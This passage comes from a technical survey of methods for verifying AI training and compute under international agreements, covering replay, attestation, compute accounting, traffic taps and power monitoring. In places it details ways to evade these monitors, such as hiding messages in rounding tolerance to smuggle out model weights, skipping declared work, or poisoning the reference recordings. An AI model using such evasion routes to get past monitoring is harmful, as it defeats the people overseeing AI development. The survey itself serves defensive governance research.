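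The estimate of 90 equations assumes that the chip adds products one at a time and rounds each total to the nearest representable number. An H100 does neither, so a proof system with these rules would reject honest training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognise that each type of chip needs its own rules and list this as an open problem. The tested software models of NVIDIA and AMD chips could supply many of these rules.

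The seven-hour estimate also looks too low for a real training step, because it covers a batch of only 2,048 tokens. Each entry in a weight gradient is a sum over every token in the batch. The same method would need more than 50 times as many equations for a batch of 4 million tokens, unless the auditor checked only part of the batch.

Sampling can also miss falsified work. The auditor checks 4,605 entries of each chosen result, so a developer who falsified 1 percent of the entries would have only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of going undetected. But a developer who changed 1,000 of the 34 million entries in a single matrix product would go undetected 87 percent of the time. For a run of 100,000 steps, the $326,000 budget pays for only ten proofs of a full step, plus 10,600 that each cover a single operation or a few layers. If 1 percent of the steps were false, the ten full-step proofs would have about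 a 10 percent chance of including one.

Claims about compute are easier to check. Each proof can include a running total of operations and show that the total is still below a declared limit. A developer who secretly trained on twice the declared data would have to use undeclared text in about half of the steps, so checking the inputs of seven random steps would give a 99 percent chance of detecting it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

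The 36-month timetable is better read as a research plan than as a forecast, because it depends on solving problems that could turn out to be much harder than expected. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 of these problems, and regard a proof of backpropagation in native floating-point arithmetic as the riskiest. Nobody has produced such a proof for a complete language model, and their target is a model with only a million parameters. If they fail, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, all of which matter for current frontier models.

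### Chips that sign what they ran

Secure hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signature. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in isolation, so that even the computer's operator can't read or alter it. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it loaded.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how attestation works on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. The verifier sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a report containing that number and evidence about its state, signed with a private attestation key. By checking the signature, the verifier can confirm that the report came from a genuine NVIDIA chip in its protected mode. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

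Attestation shows what software the machine started with, but not what data it used. To support a claim about training, the attested software would also have to hash the data it read and the weights it produced, and sign the list of hashes. Liu and Sharma's checking program keeps a similar record, and secure hardware could protect the program better than disguising its code does.

Rounding differences matter much less with attestation because nobody has to repeat the training. The signed record describes the original run on whatever chips the developer used. An honest developer with a faulty chip would also pass, since any wrong number the chip produced was part of that run.

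In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on eight B200 GPUs in one machine. Training a 41-billion-parameter dense model took 13 percent longer in BF16 and 24 percent longer in FP8, and a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters took 11 percent longer. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs caused all of the slowdown. They measured only speed and assumed the security worked.

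The protected mode causes a bigger problem for frontier training, which needs thousands of GPUs in many machines. It blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so data has to go through each machine's main processor, over an encrypted link that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows training. A new standard called TDISP would allow direct encrypted transfers, but their hardware doesn't support it yet.

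Protected mode might even change a training run's numerical results. It blocks a feature that some kernels use to combine results across GPUs, and it makes the usual timing measurements unreliable, so automatic tuners may choose different kernels. An auditor replaying a run made in protected mode should use the same mode.

Developers with older GPUs could use a protected processor instead, as Jin and colleagues did to check fine-tuning. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* keeps the random numbers, the optimizer and the model inside the protected area and uses an ordinary GPU only to compute the gradients. Spot checks of the GPU's work then need a tolerance for numerical differences again.

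The main objection to attestation is that it moves trust to the chip's maker and its keys. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. A developer with that key could sign false reports on any computer. The maker could cancel the key, but only after someone discovered the theft. Confidential computing also aims mainly to protect customers from whoever operates the machines. In an audit, the developer may be the operator, with years of physical access to the chips and perhaps a government's help.

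A country that distrusts the United States has little reason to accept a signature that depends on an American company's keys, and the United States would have little reason to accept one that depends on Huawei's. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on a few vendors, and estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect attempts to tamper with it. He also rates cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature of the tools a treaty would need.

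A verifier who doubted the chip's maker could still replay a few randomly chosen training steps on independent hardware, which might expose a forged report. But the developer would then have to train deterministically, and the verifier would again have to deal with rounding differences between chips.

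## Studies of international agreements on AI compute

An agreement on AI compute might limit the size of training runs, require governments to declare every large run, or let data centres run only approved workloads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the job of checking such rules into two parts. The verifier has to confirm that declared activity was as described and followed the rules, and that there was no undeclared activity in known or hidden data centres. Replay can directly test only declared activity, and few of the rules require an exact match.

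| What the verifier needs to know | Type of replay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a declared run stayed below a limit | Approximate | Rounding differences don't change the number of operations in a step |
| Whether known data centres also did undeclared training | Approximate, plus a count of chip-hours | Replay shows how much chip time the declared work needs |
| Whether anyone has a hidden data centre | None | There is no record to replay |
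| Whether a data centre ran only approved models | Usually approximate | A different model usually changes the outputs far more than rounding does |
| Whether a developer added a few forbidden documents, or hid messages in a model's outputs | Exact | Changes this small can fit within a tolerance |

Regulators currently base their thresholds on total operations, so a treaty built on those thresholds could work without bitwise identical results. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya expects such totals to be too coarse to catch a state that cheats in secret. The draft calls for evidence that identifies each forward pass, and an agreement that required such evidence would depend heavily on exact replay.

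### Shavit's proposal

Later designs borrow a good deal from Shavit's 2023 proposal, which has three parts:

1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, or a hash of them, where an inspector can find it later.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run. When an inspector finds a snapshot, the developer has to show which declared run produced those weights, and the verifier tests the record by replaying parts of it.
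3. Governments track AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large unregistered stock.

Inspectors would read the logs of randomly chosen chips. If a secret run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 registered chips and left a snapshot on each, checking 300 chips would give about a 95 percent chance of finding a snapshot. If the run used only 100 chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

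The snapshot and the developer's checkpoints come from the same run, so the verifier can compare them without repeating any training. But if a chip saved only a hash, at a moment between two checkpoints, the developer has to recompute the weights for that moment bit for bit. It can do this on the original type of chip, but only if the original training was deterministic.

The proposal depends on firmware that the chip's owner can't alter. Baker and colleagues warn that methods built into chips face severe security problems and might require states to replace the insecure chips they already have. Partly for that reason, much of the later work puts the monitoring equipment outside the chip.

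### Compute accounting

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did. The verifier tests the register, for example by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

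The sums are less simple than they look, because chips often do the same work twice for good reasons. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but the verifier's measurements show that the chips performed 1.5 times as many. The difference could be entirely innocent:

| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes, as declared | 1.00 × 10²⁵ |
| Repeating the forward pass during the backward pass, to save memory | 0.33 × 10²⁵ |
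| Repeating steps after chip failures | 0.17 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 1.50 × 10²⁵ |

The second row reflects a common technique. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A developer short of memory can discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. This adds two operations, which raises the total from about six to eight.

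A verifier who ignored repeated work would find 5 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained, enough for a secret run half the size of the declared one. If the treaty's limit were 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the declared run would be legal only if the limit excluded repeated work, so the parties would have to settle that in the text. Baker and colleagues outline solutions to accounting problems that include duplicated operations.

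Replaying a few steps with the declared code, even approximately, would show how many operations each step takes. But repeating a forward pass doesn't change the result of a step if the kernels are deterministic, so a developer could declare that it repeated every forward pass, skip the repeats, and use the saved 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for something else. Even an exact replay would match the developer's reported results, so the verifier would need other evidence, such as how much memory the chips had free or how long each step took.

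The verifier also has to estimate how much work the chips could have done. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. If they could have reached 50 percent, they could have performed another 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the same time. Baker and colleagues list finding the best achievable speed for a given workload as an open research problem. This uncertainty is far larger than any caused by rounding, so better estimates of chip speed would probably help more than exact replay in verifying a compute limit.

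### Committing to a data centre's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring the cables instead of the chips. Their device sits on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world, and it works as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of each outgoing network packet where the operator could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one.
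2. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. A glass splitter copies this outgoing signal to the operator, who recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The operator stores the traffic. The verifier can later choose hashes at random and demand the data behind them for inspection in a secure facility.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Some of the overwritten fields need random values, and whoever chose those values could use them to send messages. To prevent this, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two numbers.

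The largest remaining leak comes from rounding. If the verifier replays the model's answers but accepts small numerical differences, the operator can hide a message by choosing between words to which the model gives almost equal probability. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this lets through about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, which assumes that the operator controls every answer and runs the whole cluster at full capacity. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a kilobit per day. Exact replay would bring the leak from rounding close to zero.

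A tap on the outside links can't detect training inside the building. An operator could still complete a secret run there, though it would have trouble getting the results out. To monitor training directly, the taps would have to capture the gradients that chips exchange, which takes far more bandwidth. In the MIRI draft, Cankaya suggests sampling the links between chips at random.

So far the device exists only as a design. A simulation in Python handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues point to network equipment that already works at such speeds, and think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

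### Replaying samples in an isolated facility

The MIRI draft adds the facility where the replay would happen. It could be as small as three server racks in the operator's own data centre, with no connection to anything else except a few controlled links. An audit would proceed in these steps:

1. The verifier sends in a random selection of hashes over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the data behind them, along with the chip model, exact weights, software versions, parallelism layout and batch size.
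3. At least three separate computers check the hashes and repeat the computation. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
4. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the facility releases a very short answer. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

Fast AI chips are too complicated for either side to be sure that a rival hasn't tampered with them. Each party therefore uses a small, simple device to control the fast chip. This device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the recorded result, so a chip that has been tampered with can't just return the expected answer. The verifier can then use chips it doesn't trust, including those made by the other side.

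Replay has to be exact here for a reason besides hidden messages. If the three computers rounded differently, their verdicts on honest work could conflict, and the facility would keep stopping needlessly.

Cankaya assumes that a state would cheat only if it expected to stay hidden, so a modest chance of detection could deter it. This argument weakens if honest work often fails the check. A verifier needs about 3,000 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching cheating in 0.1 percent of the work. If it ran that many every day at each site, and one honest check in 100,000 failed because of a faulty chip or a software error, it would get about 11 false alarms a year per site. A state that knew this could cheat rarely and blame failed checks on the equipment.

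Cankaya recommends measuring the usual causes of false alarms before a treaty takes effect, and agreeing in advance how an investigation would proceed. The draft does not specify the procedure, but repeating the disputed computation on other machines would be a sensible first step.

### The dispute over deterministic software

The MIRI design requires operators to avoid truly random kernels and to record everything that affects rounding. One critic of the draft argues that this would be very hard to do across a fleet of machines. The framework, maths libraries, communication routines, automatic tuning, custom kernels and data pipeline would all have to be deterministic, and a single exception would stop the results from matching. Some operations have no deterministic version, chipmakers own much of the software, and any update could silently change the results. The critic also expects the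 extra work to push both honest and dishonest developers towards unmonitored chips.

Cankaya replies that determinism is already normal when a finished model runs under fixed conditions, citing the tests described earlier and DeepSeek's V4 software. Operators could keep updating their software as long as they recorded which version they used. Developers also want repeatable results for their own reasons, especially in reinforcement learning.

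With a checkpoint on record, a verifier can replay one training step without repeating the earlier ones, as Xia and colleagues did with ReplayAudit. The critic accepted the point about finished models but went too far in arguing that, because each training step depends on the one before, checking a sample would take a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues and NVIDIA reported slowdowns of between 2 and 50 percent for deterministic training, which need not be prohibitive.

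The critic's objection about scale is stronger. The published demonstrations cover single runs or single models, and none covers every job in a large company for several years. Ordinary operating systems also don't produce repeatable network packets, although the MIRI design lets operators store the traffic instead. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on finished models and checking training once the methods are ready.

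A treaty could avoid much of the problem by covering only large-scale activity. Baker and colleagues consider only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. A developer might have a handful of such runs a year, and its engineers already work hard to make them reliable. It seems realistic to require determinism for these runs, but not for every small experiment. However, a developer could split a forbidden run into jobs that look like small experiments, so the verifier would still need a less demanding way to check small jobs.

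### Two states with different chips

Replay is hardest when the two sides use different chips. Suppose the United States trains on NVIDIA GPUs and China on Huawei's Ascend chips, and each wants to check the other's runs. They have four main options, which they could combine.

The United States and China could set up guarded facilities that hold both Ascend and NVIDIA chips. The verifier would replay a Chinese run on Ascend chips and an American run on NVIDIA chips, so ordinary deterministic software would be enough for an exact match. Withholding the recorded result, as in the MIRI design, makes it harder for a rival's chip to cheat but not impossible, because the developer also supplies the inputs, which could contain a hidden instruction that a tampered chip would recognise. Export controls are another obstacle, because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and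 would have to allow exceptions.

Emulation could let each side check the other's arithmetic on processors it made itself. Cankaya writes that this requires only enough information to copy the order of the additions, but it also requires information about how the chip rounds. None of the emulators described earlier covers Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei would have to describe its arithmetic or provide chips for testing, and the verifier would still need real chips to test a description. Emulation is also slow. If a run of 10²⁵ operations has 100,000 steps, each step takes 10²⁰ operations. At the speed of Hawkeye, the simulator by Badash and colleagues, one processor would need more than a thousand years to emulate a single step.

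Both states could instead train with software that produces bit-identical results on every chip, as CertiSum does on AMD and NVIDIA chips. Each could then replay the other's work on its own hardware at normal speed. This approach requires the least trust in foreign equipment but the most cooperation beforehand. Developers in both countries would have to adopt the same arithmetic rules and accept the slowdown, and engineers would have to make the rules work on Ascend chips. Each side should also write its own version of the software, since a shared library could contain a backdoor that affects both.

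The remaining option is for the verifier to replay training on whatever chips it has and accept small differences in the results. Developers could keep their usual software but would have to save more records. The verifier would have to set the tolerance using honest runs on both kinds of chip, and a state could make the tolerance too wide by supplying unusually noisy runs. Differences between vendors can also be large in narrow number formats, as the comparison of AMD and NVIDIA chips showed.

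| Method | What the developer has to reveal or change | What the verifier has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility with both kinds of chip | Weights, data and code enter the facility, and training has to be deterministic | The guards and its own comparing device | Tampered chips and export controls |
| Emulation | The same, plus details of the chip's arithmetic and kernels | Its own processors and the tests of the emulator | Very slow, and no tested Ascend version |
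| Software with identical bits | Weights, data and code, plus a switch to shared software | The shared rules and its own chips | Slower training, and no published test on Ascend |
| Tolerance | Weights, data and code, with little change to training | The honest runs that set the limit | Small violations can pass |

All of these methods let the checking machines handle the weights and data, and only control what leaves the room. Even a few leaked bits could matter to the developer, because the verifier's own equipment would be working on the developer's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that problem, but they aren't ready for frontier training.

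For an agreement in the next few years, the best choice is probably to combine the first and last methods. The verifier could replay a training step exactly on the developer's type of chip, which it doesn't trust, and then approximately on its own trusted chips. To escape detection, a cheating state would need both a tampered chip and a violation small enough to fall within the tolerance of the approximate replay. This would make a large violation very hard to hide, though it wouldn't rule out a subtle backdoor.

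### Measuring a chip's current

Some checks are unaffected by rounding differences because they never repeat a calculation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested whether a verifier can detect hidden training from the current a GPU draws. The sensor clamps around a supply cable, so it doesn't rely on the GPU's software.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA H200 while the chip trained a small language model, ran the model, did other work or sat idle. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities (reading prompts, generating text and idling), using no examples of training. The system checked new recordings in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows did not fit the statistical model. In earlier studies, researchers instead used examples of training to teach a classifier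 to recognise it.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows of training flagged, including five ways of disguising it | At least 99.9% |
| Short episodes of training hidden between periods of text generation | All 188 detected |
| Typical delay before a new alarm | 3.0 seconds |
| Windows of permitted text generation flagged | 0.6% |
| Windows of permitted idling flagged | 0.1% |
| Alarms during 8.8 hours of permitted activity | 1 |

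The detection rates are impressive, but the results on delay and false alarms are less reassuring. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, so the delay comes from the other 141. There were no false alarms in 8.8 hours, but the GPU generated text for less than half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. The true false-alarm rate during text generation could therefore be as high as about six per hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU would mean more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 GPUs. Inspectors couldn't investigate all of those, so the verifier would have to combine readings from many chips or require a longer run of unfamiliar windows before raising an alarm.

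The method also depends on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with about 28 minutes of these recordings. When 90 seconds of training were added to them, the monitor missed one disguise, in which training and text generation shared the GPU. The monitor still recognised ordinary training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an obvious test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recordings closely and test the monitor with well-disguised training.

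Hardware and software differences also affect this detector, although rounding doesn't. With a reference from one session, it flagged 29 percent of ordinary text generation on other days, even on the same GPU. Kimpson did not test a second type of chip, several GPUs on one sensor, or an operator who adapts to the detector. The study also didn't test a diluted form of LoRA fine-tuning, the disguise that had worked best against earlier classifiers. This disguise had reduced their detection rates to between 43 and 88 percent, although a further test in one of the earlier studies brought the rate back to at least 98 percent.

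An alarm shows only that a GPU did something undeclared, not what data or model it used or even whether the work was AI. But the method could fill a gap in compute accounting. Earlier work that Kimpson cites found that power measurements put a much tighter limit on hidden computing when the verifier can rerun the declared work and so knows how much power it should use.

### Limiting bandwidth and inspecting sites

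Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the data flow in and out of small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens per second and a token takes four bytes, the group needs to send about 1 megabyte per second. The gradients of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes in BF16, so sending them out once at that rate would take more than two days.

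In practice, services wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, according to Cankaya and colleagues. A limit that allowed for this would also allow the gradients to be sent out in about an hour, so the verifier would have to require a more compact format. Methods that let chips exchange gradients less often would weaken the limit further. Still, inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any weights, data or code.

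*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, while only three include rerunning declared work. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and confirm that chips stay where they should. Scher and Thiergart say that states could begin inspections immediately if they granted access, whereas most technical methods need years of development.

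Hidden sites are a more basic problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. By the earlier arithmetic, a site of that size could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. A treaty with a lower limit has to rely more on tracking chips and on human sources. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, partly because these need no new technology.

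Research groups have located only some of the world's AI chips. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI identified the sites of about 15 percent and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Governments could learn much more through inspections and sales records, but even perfect replay of every declared run would give them no information about undeclared chips.

### What the United States and China have agreed

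By autumn 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not announced any limit on compute. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Soon afterwards, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also planned to improve crisis communication between their militaries.

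On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the next meeting, in Shenzhen, would take the dialogue further. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

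An incident channel can work without verification of training, because one government reports a problem and the other decides how to respond. A compute limit would require a definition of which operations count, a list of chips, access to data centres, and records detailed enough to replay. The plan to share testing methods is more relevant to hardware differences. If American and Chinese laboratories tested the same model on different chips, they could get different scores and would need to know how large a gap to expect.

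Researchers are already studying what a more ambitious agreement might need. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, covers how the two countries could turn shared goals into specific claims that each can check. Shih and colleagues group verification methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and acknowledge that some methods are much more mature than others. They also discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. Replaying a public model's training on NVIDIA and Ascend chips would be a modest first project, because neither side would have to reveal secret weights or data.
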